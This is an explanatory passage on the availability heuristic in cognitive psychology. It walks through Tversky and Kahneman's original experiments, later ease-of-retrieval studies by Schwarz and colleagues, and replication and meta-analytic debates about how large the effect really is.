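# Availability and hindsight bias: how the heuristics work and whether the errors can be reduced

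## What are heuristics and biases?

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For instance, someone who can easily think of several acquaintances with heart trouble will probably rate the risk of a heart attack in middle age as high. Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was, or how well they had predicted it, once they know how it turned out. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, introduced the availability heuristic in the early 1970s, and Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975.

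A heuristic is a simple rule that a person uses to replace a hard judgment with an easier one. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgments from a stated standard of correctness, and researchers can establish one without knowing how people reached those judgments. Heuristics can produce biases, but they also produce many correct answers, and some biases may have nothing to do with heuristics. The term "hindsight bias" refers to an error without specifying its cause, but "availability heuristic" refers to a proposed mental process, so showing that people use it requires evidence about how they reach their judgments.

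### The same rule, right and wrong

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, pointed out that people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. A walker would need instruments to measure the distance to a ridge, but can easily notice whether it looks crisp or blurred. Judging distance by sharpness is a reasonable rule because, within a single scene, farther things look less sharp. But the walker will tend to place the ridge too far away on a hazy morning and too near in very clear air. Weather also affects how sharp things look, so anyone who knows the weather can predict the direction of the error.

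Availability works the same way. Examples of common things usually come to mind faster than examples of rare ones, so ease of recall is a reasonable clue to frequency. But a recent or striking event also comes to mind quickly, even if it is rare.

Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1974 that heuristics are in general "quite useful" but sometimes lead to "severe and systematic errors". Readers have often remembered only the errors, partly because nearly all the article's evidence concerns failures, although it also gives reasons for thinking that heuristics usually work. There was a good methodological reason for focusing on failures. When a rule of thumb and a proper calculation give the same answer, an experimenter cannot tell which of them a person used. When the answers differ, the particular mistake reveals the rule. The experiments therefore concentrated on problems where the heuristics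 would fail, so they cannot show how often people go wrong in everyday life.

### What it takes to call a judgment biased

A bias is an error that tends in one direction, so a single wrong answer doesn't establish one. Suppose a ridge is 10 kilometres away and five walkers guess 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Four of them are wrong, but their average is right. In haze, five others guess 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. These guesses are no more scattered, but they average 13 and are all too high, which is a bias. The difference matters in practice because averaging more people's answers cancels random error but doesn't remove a bias.

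To detect a bias, a researcher needs a normative standard, which is the correct answer or rule used to score a judgment, such as a count or the laws of probability. When someone estimates how far away a ridge is, the standard is the measured distance. Many interesting judgments have no such fact to check them against. If someone says there is an 80 percent chance that a stranger is an engineer, and the stranger turns out to be a lawyer, the estimate may still have been a good one.

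Researchers sometimes check whether a set of answers obeys a rule that the answers should jointly satisfy. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described, subjects read short personality sketches of people said to be chosen at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. The experimenters told some subjects that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. For each sketch, subjects gave the probability that the person was an engineer.

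The two sets of answers should differ by a known amount, even though nobody can say what the right probability was for any one sketch. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the odds after reading a sketch equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better the sketch fits engineers than lawyers. That multiplier is the same in both conditions because everybody read the same sketches. So the odds in the 70-engineer condition should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4 times the odds in the 30-engineer condition. If a sketch fits engineers twice as well as lawyers, for example, the two probabilities should be about 82 and 46 percent.

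The subjects in the two conditions gave practically the same probabilities. They knew how to use the proportions, since they answered 70 percent in one condition and 30 percent in the other when they had no sketch to read. But when they read a sketch of a man called Dick, which the experimenters had written to contain no clue to his profession, they ignored the proportions and answered 50 percent in both conditions.

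Another standard is calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. About 90 percent of the things a person calls 90 percent likely should happen. Several investigators had asked people for a range that they were 98 percent sure contained some quantity, such as a stock market index. In most of these studies the true value fell outside the range about 30 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a well-calibrated judge. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people do not notice their own poor calibration because they would have to group their past predictions by confidence and count the successes, which hardly anybody does.

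### Disputed definitions

Neither term has a settled meaning. The philosophical critique *Knowledge, behaviour, and policy* notes that Tversky and Kahneman never defined "heuristic" precisely. Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) tried to fix this by treating heuristics as methods that make a judgment take less effort than the best possible procedure would. Guercini, Katsikopoulos and Marewski (2025), in *Editorial for special issue*, found that the word's meaning still varied a good deal between research programmes. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Heuristics and Biases*, argues that both categories are too mixed to be real kinds of thing in the mind, though some of their sub-categories may be. If that is right, a finding about one heuristic or bias need not hold for another, so each needs its own tests.

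The most careful recent definition of "cognitive bias" is Nadurak's, published in *Memory & Cognition* in 2025 and quoted in the Wikipedia article *Cognitive bias*. It defines a cognitive bias partly by its cause, as a systematic error that arises when people trying to find something out unknowingly stray from that goal because they rely on irrelevant or only partly relevant information and ignore what is relevant.

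One advantage of Nadurak's definition is that it excludes a salesman who exaggerates on purpose, because he is not trying to get at the truth. It also fits availability well, since ease of recall is a partly relevant clue. However, experimenters who have only people's answers cannot tell what information those people used or whether they knew they were making an error. Under this definition, many bias researchers would have to establish a mechanism before they could report a bias. The plainer definition, a systematic departure from a stated standard, lets researchers establish the error first and then argue about its cause. Its weakness is that whether an answer counts as biased depends on the standard chosen, and critics have attacked the standards Tversky and Kahneman chose.

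### Where the programme came from

Kahneman and Tversky began collaborating in 1969, when Kahneman invited Tversky to speak in a seminar on applied psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that they started talking about errors of judgment as soon as the seminar ended. Their research grew out of the realisation that intuitive predictions do not follow the laws of probability or the principles of statistics.

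This contradicted a widely respected view. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) describes how, during the Cold War, economists and other social scientists came to picture people as rational, with consistent preferences, maximising their expected benefit and updating their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Gigerenzer, a long-standing critic of Tversky and Kahneman, adds that the two attacked this picture as a description of how people think but kept it as the universal standard for how they should think.

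Psychologists held a milder version of the same view, that people use Bayes's rule but do so cautiously. The American psychologist Ward Edwards had found that people revise their odds in the right direction but by too little, a tendency he called conservatism.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people often weren't using Bayes's rule at all, even cautiously, and a puzzle about an urn shows why. The urn holds red and white balls, two thirds of one colour and one third of the other, and the question is whether most are red. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white. Another draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. Each red ball doubles the odds in favour of a red majority and each white ball halves them, so only the surplus of red over white matters. The smaller sample has a surplus of 3, which gives odds of 8 to 1, and the larger has a surplus of 4, which gives 16 to 1. The larger sample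 is therefore stronger evidence, but most people feel that the smaller one is, because 80 percent of its balls are red, compared with 60 percent of the larger sample. Someone using Bayes's rule too cautiously would understate both odds but still rank the samples correctly.

Tversky and Kahneman also rejected the idea that such errors come from wishful thinking. Subjects still made several of the worst mistakes when the experimenters paid them for correct answers. Training did not fully protect people either. In 1971 Tversky and Kahneman reported that experienced research psychologists trusted the results of small samples far too much. Their papers on representativeness, prediction and availability followed in 1972 and 1973. They spent most of 1973 writing and rewriting a summary, which *Science* published on 27 September 1974.

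The approach proved easy to extend. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) mentions the psychologist Jonathan Baron's list of 53 biases. The length of the list is not very impressive, since adding an entry requires only a standard and a consistent deviation from it.

### The three heuristics

The 1974 article covers representativeness, availability, and adjustment from an anchor.

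People who judge by representativeness estimate the probability that a thing belongs to a category by how closely it resembles the category's typical member. In the standard example, people are asked whether Steve, a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail, is more likely to be a farmer or a librarian. He sounds like a librarian, but people who judge only by resemblance overlook the fact that there are many more farmers. In the engineers and lawyers experiment, people also neglected how common each occupation was.

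Resemblance does not depend on sample size either. Tversky and Kahneman told 95 students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked which would record more days in a year on which over 60 percent of the babies were boys. The small hospital would have roughly 55 such days and the large one 25, because small samples tend to stray further from 50 percent. Of the students, 21 chose the small hospital, 21 chose the large one, and 53 thought the two would be about the same.

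Availability, as above, is judging by the ease with which instances or associations come to mind.

Anchoring and adjustment is the habit of starting from an initial number and moving away from it, usually not far enough. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and what the percentage actually was. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the number 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. This gap is an error whatever the true figure is, because the wheel carries no information about the United Nations. *Clarifying the muddle*, a paper on biases in medicine, points out that an anchor can serve well when it is reliable.

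### Reading an effect size

Most experiments on these biases compare the averages of two groups. The gap between averages is hard to interpret without knowing how widely individual scores vary, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of that spread. The result is called the effect size, d.

Suppose one group reads about a historical conflict and rates, from 0 to 100, how likely a certain outcome was. Another group does the same after learning that this outcome occurred. The uninformed group averages 50, the informed group averages 58, and the standard deviation within each group is 20. The effect size d is then (58 − 50) ÷ 20 = 0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the informed group rates the outcome as more likely than about 66 percent of the uninformed group do. With no effect, that figure would be 50 percent. With a d of 0.2 it would be 58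 percent, and with a d of 0.8 it would be 79 percent. The two groups in the example still overlap heavily, so a randomly chosen informed person would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen uninformed person only about 61 percent of the time. Some researchers report g, which is d with a small correction for small samples.

The same 8-point gap would give a d of 0.8 if the standard deviation were 10, so a large d can come from subjects who vary little as well as from a powerful cause. Also, d measures the distance between two groups, not how far either is from the correct answer. If people overestimate something by 20 points and a training course removes 8 of them, the course may have a respectable d of 0.4, but the people who took it will still overestimate by 12 points.

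## What did the first experiments on availability find?

Repetition has long been known to strengthen associations in memory. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people who use the availability heuristic reason backwards from this fact, taking easy recall as a sign that they have met something often.

Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, but other factors, such as fame, also make examples easier to recall, so people who judge this way should overestimate how many famous cases there are. An experimenter can test this idea by finding two classes where the one that is easier to think of is no larger than the other, and predicting which way people will err.

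Tversky and Kahneman used "ease" to describe three mental operations. A person can recall instances, as when estimating a town's divorce rate from divorces among acquaintances. A person can also construct instances, such as ways a politician might lose an election. Or a person can sense how strongly one idea brings another to mind. People can judge how easy an operation would be without completing it, just as they can sense that a puzzle is hard without solving it.

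The paper reports ten studies with about 1,500 people, many of them American university students or pupils at Israeli high schools.

### Can people tell how much they will recall?

The heuristic depends on people having a reliable sense of how easily things come to mind, so the first two studies tested that sense. In the first, 42 people saw grids of nine letters. For some grids they had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make in two minutes, and for others they made the words. The average number made ranged from 1.3 for the hardest grid to 22.4 for the easiest. Across the 16 grids, the average estimates and average results had a correlation of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect correlation). The second study gave 28 people categories such as flowers or Russian novelists instead of letters, and the correlation was 0.93.

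These figures compare group averages, so they don't show that each individual predicts this well. The subjects had also practised on six problems, making an estimate and then immediately trying the task. Their estimates were too cautious at both ends, at 4.9 words for the hardest grid and 16.0 for the easiest. Still, people clearly could rank the tasks after a few seconds' thought. The other studies examined whether people use this ability when asked about frequency.

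### Letters in words

Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether a word picked at random from an English text is more likely to start with K or to have K as its third letter. Words are much easier to think of by their first letter, so people who judge by ease should choose the first position. But in the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, K is about twice as common in third place.

In a count of English words, eight consonants appeared more often in the third position than in the first. Tversky and Kahneman dropped X and Z because they are rare, and D because it came third more often only in three-letter words. They asked 152 people about the remaining five, K, L, N, R and V, and told them that the count excluded words of fewer than three letters. Of these people, 105 thought the first position was likelier for most of the letters, and 47 thought the third was. For each letter, a majority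 wrongly chose the first position, and the median estimate was that the letter came first twice as often as third. The pattern was the same when each person judged only one letter and when different people judged the two positions, and paying people for accuracy made no difference.

The letter count used to judge the subjects' answers was itself only a sample. Mark Mayzner made the count in the 1960s and described it decades later in a letter to Peter Norvig of Google, which Norvig quotes in *English Letter Frequency Counts*. Mayzner took 200 words from each of 100 sources and recorded only words of three to seven letters. In Norvig's own tally of 743 billion words from scanned books, about a fifth of the words with three or more letters have at least eight, so Mayzner's count left out many of the words the subjects had to judge. The two-to-one figure for K is therefore approximate, though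 this alone is no reason to think the direction is wrong.

The answers can also be explained without availability. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, repeat the objection that 12 of the 20 consonants are more common in the first position than in the third, so a sensible general guess about consonants would be wrong for the five tested.

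The letter study became a textbook example, but it did not hold up well when Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated it with students at 20 American and Canadian universities and an online sample. Under the original scoring, 1,612 of 3,088 people (52 percent) favoured the first position for most of the letters, compared with 69 percent in 1973. The effect size, d, fell from 0.82 to 0.09. The margin of error for the new figure runs from 0.02 to 0.16, so the effect is probably not zero, but it is tiny. People favoured the first position for K and L and the third for N, and split about evenly on R and V.

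Ebersole and colleagues found a much larger effect, a d of 0.50, with a second measure. The original score is based on which position people chose for most of the letters, regardless of how strongly they leaned. The second measure uses people's numerical estimates of how often a letter appears in one position for every ten times it appears in the other, averaged over the five letters. Someone who thinks K and L are five times as common at the start of words, and N, R and V only slightly more common in third place, counts against availability on the first measure but strongly for it on the second. After the researchers dropped 18 people with extreme answers, 2,902 remained.

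However, the published description of the second measure is inconsistent. Ebersole and colleagues write that people estimated how often a letter came first for every ten times it came third. On that wording, an answer below ten means the letter is more common in third place, and the scoring formula gives such answers negative scores. The average score was negative, yet the researchers interpret negative scores as favouring first place. They probably described the question the wrong way round, because an average of this size corresponds to a ratio of about 1.8 to 1, close to the 1973 median of 2 to 1. But if the wording is right, people leaned towards the correct answer.

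FORRT's *Availability*, the entry for the 1973 paper in an online atlas of replications, lists this replication as successful but gives only the result from the second measure. It would be fairer to say that the original measure showed a very weak effect and the second showed a moderate one, whose direction needs checking against the raw data.

### Paths and committees

Other studies used problems that have an exact answer but too many instances to list. In one, people saw two patterns of X's. Pattern A had three rows of eight, and pattern B had nine rows of two. A path runs from the top row to the bottom and passes through one X in each row. Both patterns have 512 paths, since 8 × 8 × 8 and 2 to the ninth power both equal 512.

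Of 54 people, 46 saw more paths in A, and the median estimates were 40 for A and 18 for B. Tversky and Kahneman argued that A's paths are easier to picture because they are shorter and overlap less. On average, two paths in A share an eighth of their X's, while two in B share half. A also has eight straight columns that people can see at a glance, and B has two.

The committee problem works in a similar way. Ten people can form 45 different committees of two (10 × 9 ÷ 2, because each pair is counted twice). Choosing eight members is the same as choosing two to leave out, so there are also 45 committees of eight, though these look harder to count. The number peaks at 252 for committees of five.

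Tversky and Kahneman asked 118 people, in four groups, to estimate how many different committees of a given size could be formed from ten people. The median estimates fell as the committees got larger, though the correct number rises until committees have five members and then falls. Small committees are easier to imagine, because ten people divide into five separate pairs, while any two committees of eight must share at least six members. Another 178 people gave very similar estimates for a mathematically identical problem, the number of ways a bus could make a given number of stops along a route with ten stations.

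The agreement between the two versions shows that the error is not specific to committees. But the researchers recorded only estimates, not how easily committees came to mind, and people who divided ten by the committee size and scaled up would have made the same mistake.

People also underestimated nearly all the totals, and Tversky and Kahneman thought this was because people extrapolate from a first impression. To test this, they gave people five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order, presumably because the first few steps give smaller results. The correct answer is 40,320. The task doesn't involve recalling examples, so it is better evidence for anchoring than for availability.

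### The same problem in two wordings

If people calculated probabilities, they would give the same answer to two wordings of one problem. The seventh study tested this with a grid of six rows, each containing five X's and one O. Subjects estimated what percentage of the paths from top to bottom would pass through six X's, through five X's and one O, and so on.

The grid has six rows, each with five X's and one O, so there are 6 to the sixth power, or 46,656, paths that take one symbol from each row. A path made only of X's has five choices in every row, which gives 15,625 paths, or 33 percent. A path with exactly one O can have it in any of the six rows and has five choices in each of the others, which gives 6 × 3,125 = 18,750 paths, or 40 percent. But 54 of 73 people thought there were more all-X paths, and 13 thought there were fewer. Each row has so many X's that an all-X path is the easiest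 kind to trace.

Tversky and Kahneman then offered 50 Stanford undergraduates a dollar for correctly saying which of the two kinds was more common. Thirty-eight of them (76 percent) chose wrongly, compared with 74 percent of the unpaid group, so this modest prize apparently did not improve accuracy.

The second wording described a card game in which each of six players receives one card from a well-shuffled deck. Five sixths of the cards carry an X and the rest an O. The chances are the same as in the path problem, but this time 71 of 82 people correctly said that five X's and one O would come up more often than six X's.

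Tversky and Kahneman had predicted the switch. The grid displays individual paths, so people judge by how easily they can trace them. The card problem gives the proportion of X's but no individual cases, so people judge by representativeness and pick the result that looks most like the deck. Five X's out of six matches it exactly. On this account, the people who got the card problem right used a different shortcut that happened to give the correct answer, and reasoned no better than the others.

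The experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that people calculate, even roughly. It also exposes a weakness in the theory, because two heuristics that predict opposite answers can explain almost any result unless a rule specifies beforehand which one people will use. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that displaying instances prompts availability and stating general features prompts representativeness, but this study is the paper's only test of that rule.

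### Famous names

In the studies of letters, paths and committees, what was easy to think of was inferred from the nature of the problem. The eighth study measured recall directly. People listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, and in others the sexes were reversed. One group wrote down all the names they could remember, which on average came to about 65 percent of the famous names but only 42 percent of the others. A separate group of 99 judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

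The more memorable names also seemed more numerous. That does not prove that memory caused the judgment, since fame might have influenced recall and judgment independently. Lewandowsky and Smith (1983), in *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances*, tested this by making the obscure names easier to remember. In their main experiment, 36 people saw lists of 30 men and 30 women, with one sex famous and the other taken from the telephone directory. People recalled 6 percent of the obscure names when each name appeared once, and 41 percent when the obscure names appeared five times.

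Lewandowsky and Smith told people to count different names and ignore repeats. With no repetition, people overestimated the share of famous names. With five repetitions, they thought the sex with the obscure names made up 53 percent of the list, although the true figure was still 50.

People may have failed to ignore the repeats, which would produce the same result even if availability played no part, so the second method matters more. Lewandowsky and Smith showed each obscure name only once but kept it on the screen for longer, and in one condition made the colours flash. This also raised the estimates, but it raised recall only from 6 to 9 percent, so the test was weak. Individuals' recall and estimates were also only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.24 over all the lists.

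### Illusory correlation

Tversky and Kahneman used availability to explain an effect that the psychologist Loren Chapman had reported in 1967. Chapman showed people pairs of words in which each word from one set appeared equally often with each word from another. Afterwards, people reported seeing "lion" with "tiger" more often than with "eggs", and "bacon" with "eggs" more often than with "tiger". The effect is called illusory correlation because people saw a link in the list that was not there.

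Later experiments by Loren and Jean Chapman showed that this can matter in practice. They gave people with no clinical training the diagnoses and test results of imaginary patients, including drawings from the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws a human figure. The judges greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes. Suspicion makes people think of eyes, and the judges had arrived on their own at a belief that clinicians already held without evidence. They made the same error even when the Chapmans arranged the cases so that suspicious patients drew peculiar eyes less often than other patients did.

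Tversky and Kahneman argued that things that occur together become associated, so people treat a strong association as a sign that two things have often occurred together. But lion and tiger are already strongly associated before the experiment, so people mistake that association for evidence that the list often paired them.

The last two studies tested this account. In the ninth, 98 people heard 20 word pairs, each two or three times. Half the pairs were related, such as "knife" and "fork", and half were unrelated, such as "head" and "fork". Some of the listeners then saw the first word of each pair and had to supply the second. For pairs heard three times, they recalled the second word for 85 percent of the related pairs and 41 percent of the unrelated ones. The other listeners judged whether each pair had come up two or three times, and gave higher answers for the related pairs.

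The tenth study used pairs of personality traits, such as "selfish" and "greedy", and paired each trait with only one other. Recall was 41 percent for related pairs and 19 percent for unrelated ones. Another group, who had heard the same recording, rated how likely they would have been to remember each pair, and their average ratings correlated 0.84 with actual recall. The bias in judged frequency appeared again, but Tversky and Kahneman called it "slight", and people's judgments were accurate on the whole.

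Both recall tests probably exaggerate the difference in memory, because someone who sees "knife" can guess "fork" without remembering anything. The studies support a connection between association and judged frequency, but they give less reason to think that the resulting errors are usually large, at least for short lists that people have just heard. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that availability is only one way of judging frequency, and that people are generally good at judging the relative frequency of events they have watched many times.

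### Events that happen only once

The problems in these studies all have answers that somebody could find by counting. Most important decisions involve single events, such as a particular couple's divorce or a particular patient's recovery, whose likelihood can't be found that way. At the end of the paper, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people also judge the likelihood of such events by availability, either by recalling similar cases or by imagining how the event could come about.

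Their example of recalling cases is a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. The useful figure is what share of similar patients have done so. But suicide attempts are memorable, so the clinician may think first of patients who made one and notice that nearly all of them were severely depressed. If 10 of the clinician's 200 severely depressed patients attempted suicide, and only 2 other patients did, then 83 percent of the patients who attempted suicide were severely depressed, but only 5 percent of the severely depressed patients attempted suicide. Someone who starts from the memorable cases can easily confuse the two figures.

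When an event seems to have no precedent, people make up scenarios, or stories that lead from the present to the event. If no plausible story comes to mind, they think the event nearly impossible. If many do, or if one is especially compelling, they think it likely. Tversky and Kahneman expected this to cause several errors. People would favour simple stories in which only one or two things change, because it is hard to imagine many factors changing together. In a game or a war, they would find their own plans easier to imagine than their opponent's, and would underestimate the opponent's initiative. A vivid story would also make it harder to think of others that end differently.

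Tversky and Kahneman observed that a film about an accidental nuclear war can make one seem more likely for a while, as seeing an overturned car by the road does for accidents. The geographer Robert Kates had reported in 1962 that people who managed property on flood plains treated the worst recent flood as the limit of what they needed to worry about. Tversky and Kahneman also thought that people dwell on extreme outcomes, such as winning a sweepstake or dying in a plane crash, and so overestimate how likely they are. Other researchers soon applied this idea to causes of death.

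None of the ten studies tests any of this, and the authors presented it as speculation. They argued that it was still worth taking seriously because, even if nobody can know the true probability of a unique event, knowing which heuristic a person used may show whether the estimate is too high or too low. They hoped such analysis would help people make fewer errors. But applying it requires finding out which heuristic a person is using in a particular case, and the path and card problems suggest that a change of wording can be enough to change the heuristic.

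## Do people judge by what they recall or by how easily they recall it?

The listeners who misjudged the lists of famous names may have relied on how easily the names came to mind. Or they may have recalled some names, noticed that most belonged to one sex, and answered accordingly. Both processes would produce the same wrong answer. The letter study is ambiguous in the same way, since words that start with K are both easier to think of and easier to list in large numbers.

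Schwarz, Bless and colleagues tried to answer this question in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991). They cited the psychologist Shelley Taylor, who had remarked in 1982 that the availability heuristic would be rather trivial if people judged only by the examples they recalled, because all judgments depend on what comes to mind. The theory is more surprising if people treat the feeling of ease itself as evidence. It then predicts that asking someone for many examples of a thing could make it seem rarer, because the later examples are hard to find. Psychologists have used the same reasoning to explain why some remedies for hindsight bias backfire.

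Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper supports both readings. As Sedlmeier and colleagues point out, it describes people sensing how easy recall would be without recalling anything, but also proposes measuring availability by the number of instances people retrieve.

Making names more memorable does not separate what people recall from how easily they recall it either. In addition to the experiment with flashing names, Lewandowsky and Smith showed 95 students a list of 20 famous women and 15 unknown men, with each man's name appearing three times. The students estimated that 56 percent of the people listed were women, almost exactly the true 57 percent. For another list with the same share of famous names but no repeats, they estimated 64 percent. Warning people beforehand that they would have to estimate the proportions made no reliable difference. Memorability seems to shift estimates of a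 category's size, at least when it comes from repetition. But repeated names probably come to mind both more easily and in greater numbers, and Lewandowsky and Smith conceded that their argument was still correlational.

### Six examples or twelve

Schwarz and colleagues needed a task in which the number of examples people recalled and the ease of recalling them would lead to opposite judgments. They asked 40 female students at a German university to describe 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. In pretests, most people could easily produce eight or nine examples but struggled to get past ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness, insecurity and anxiety on 10-point scales, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score.

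Someone who judges by content should feel more assertive after listing 12 assertive acts than after listing 6. The students showed the opposite pattern. Those who listed 6 assertive acts rated their own assertiveness at 6.3 on average, and those who listed 12 rated it at 5.2. Among those who described unassertive behaviour, the average rose from 5.2 with 6 examples to 6.2 with 12. Students who listed 12 assertive acts therefore rated themselves as less assertive than those who listed 12 unassertive ones. Schwarz and colleagues thought the students had reasoned that they could not be very assertive if examples were so hard to find.

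With 9 or 10 students in each group, this pattern fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It reached significance in a second experiment with 158 students, though the differences shrank to about half a point on a 9-point scale. That experiment also tested whether people run out of good examples and fill the list with weak ones. Two judges rated the last two examples from a sample of the lists, and the last two in lists of 12 were, if anything, more extreme than the last two in lists of 6.

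In the third experiment, Schwarz and colleagues played meditation music to 78 women through headphones while they listed their examples. Some women were told that the music helped people remember assertive moments, and others that it helped people remember insecure ones. A woman who easily listed 6 assertive acts could attribute the ease to music that supposedly helped, and one who struggled to list 12 could attribute the difficulty to music that supposedly brought back insecure memories. If people judge by how easily examples come to mind, they should stop relying on that feeling when they can attribute it to the music.

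The average self-ratings, on a 9-point scale where higher means more assertive, were as follows.

| Behaviour recalled | Music could not explain the feeling: 6 examples | 12 examples | Music could explain the feeling: 6 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Unassertive | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

When the music could not explain how easy or hard recall felt, 6 assertive examples again led to higher ratings than 12. The pattern reversed when the music could explain the feeling. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people who distrust the feeling rely instead on the content of what they recall.

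The table supports this only in part. Being able to blame the music for difficulty barely changed the ratings of the women who listed 12 examples (4.5 against 4.8, and 4.4 against 4.0). Nearly all of the reversal came from those who listed 6 and could credit the music for the ease. Among these women, those who had listed assertive acts rated themselves less assertive than those who had listed unassertive ones, whereas people judging by content would do the opposite. Schwarz and colleagues suggested that these women came to doubt that their examples were typical. That is possible, but it makes the theory more flexible. The groups again had only 9 or 10 people each, and in this experiment the women did not find 12 examples reliably harder to produce than 6.

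### The same number of words

Self-ratings might be a special case, because people may pay more attention to their feelings when they judge themselves. Wänke, Schwarz and Bless therefore went back to letters in *The Availability Heuristic Revisited* (1992), a working paper that became a journal article in 1995. They had 28 students at the University of Mannheim write down ten words with T in third place and then ten words starting with T. Everyone produced the same number of each, so the number of words recalled could not favour either position.

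Two groups wrote the words starting with T on paper printed with pale rows of the letter. The experimenters told one group that the rows would help them think of such words and told the other that the rows would interfere. A control group used blank paper. Everyone then rated which kind of word was more common, from 1 (many more with T third) to 8 (many more with T first).

The average was 3.8 among those who thought the paper had helped, 5.4 in the control group and 6.1 among those who thought it had hindered them. All three groups had found words starting with T about equally easy to recall, so they differed in how much they trusted that ease as a sign of frequency. This design is better controlled than the one with 6 and 12 examples, because the two groups with printed paper listed the same number of words on the same paper. The difference between these two groups was also the clearest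 statistically, while the gap between the control group and those who thought the paper had hindered them could easily be due to chance. With about nine people in each group, the experiment shows that people can use ease of recall to judge frequency, but it gives only a rough idea of how much they do.

### How large is the effect?

Hundreds of researchers later asked people for few or many examples, on topics from health risks to politicians. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 of these studies from 142 papers. Where the original researchers expected the standard effect, the average correlation between having the easier task and giving the higher judgment was 0.25 (a d of about 0.5).

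That average is probably too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Weingarten and Hutchinson estimated that the true correlation, after correcting for this publication bias, was between 0.16 and 0.19, or a d of 0.3 to 0.4. In studies where people judged something other than what they had recalled, such as how far away New York felt after they listed reasons to like it, the corrected effect was not reliably above zero.

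Weingarten and Hutchinson also estimated how much of the effect runs through felt ease. Many researchers had asked people how hard the task was, so the effect could be split into two parts. One is the influence of the task on felt ease multiplied by the influence of felt ease on the judgment, and the other is the remainder. The two parts were about equal, at 0.11 each. After allowing for errors in measuring ease, and for people whose general self-confidence affects both their ease ratings and their judgments, they estimated that ease accounts for between a third and a half of the effect.

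Counting examples cannot account for the rest, since it would push judgments the other way. People who must list many examples may also start to think of counterexamples, or ease may make them more confident in the examples they have. Weingarten and Hutchinson could not tell which of these happens, because few studies had measured either.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks there may be hardly any ease-of-retrieval effect. In Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), he reanalysed Weingarten and Hutchinson's data and disagreed with them about one step in the correction for publication bias. Small studies need a large effect to reach significance, so if journals favour significant results, the small published studies will show the largest effects. To correct for this, researchers plot each study's result against its imprecision, then extend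 the fitted line to zero imprecision to estimate what an enormous study would find. Weingarten and Hutchinson got a correlation of 0.10 with a straight line and 0.19 with a curved one. By convention, researchers use the curved-line estimate if the straight-line estimate is reliably above zero.

When Schimmack gave larger studies more weight, the straight line ended at 0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the same convention gives no reason to use the curve. He traced the difference largely to seven data points, each from fewer than ten people. Six of them came from one dissertation on 198 children, whose results had been split into very small groups by age and topic. Unimpressive results from tiny samples make small studies look less inflated, so the correction becomes too weak. He also compiled his own set of 128 published studies, of which 83 percent had significant results,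 and estimated that only about 8 percent would have been significant without selective reporting. *Ease of retrieval experiences and judgment* (2021), another meta-analysis, reports no detectable publication bias. That is hard to accept because Weingarten and Hutchinson, who defend the effect, found smaller effects in unpublished studies.

Large replications avoid most of these problems, and their results support the sceptics. According to Schimmack, David Yeager and colleagues repeated 12 experiments with a large nationally representative sample, and the assertiveness study, with about 1,325 people, was the only one that failed to replicate. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated it in 2021 with 661 people and also failed to find the effect. The statistics Schimmack quotes from the two studies imply a d of no more than about 0.1 in each, and studies of this size would almost certainly have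 detected a d of 0.4.

Groncki and colleagues also ran three studies, with 312 to 350 people each, on whether ease of recall affects eyewitnesses' confidence. They found no effect, although the longer list felt harder in three of their four studies. Participants apparently did not use that feeling to judge their confidence, or used it too little to matter.

These failures are strong evidence against the claim that difficulty usually outweighs content, but weaker evidence that ease has no influence, because the task sets the two against each other. Recalling 12 examples could make people feel more assertive while the struggle to find them makes them feel less so, and the two influences could cancel out. People also have settled views of their own assertiveness, which a few minutes of listing may not change. Schimmack found stronger evidence where people had less to base their judgments on.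 In one set of studies, people who recalled a few low-priced products rated a shop as cheaper than did people who had to recall many. In another, people who had to recall many facts about an event such as New Year's Eve rated their memory of it as worse. These results also need large replications, but such judgments are a more promising place to look for the effect than personality ratings.

### A rival explanation for the letters

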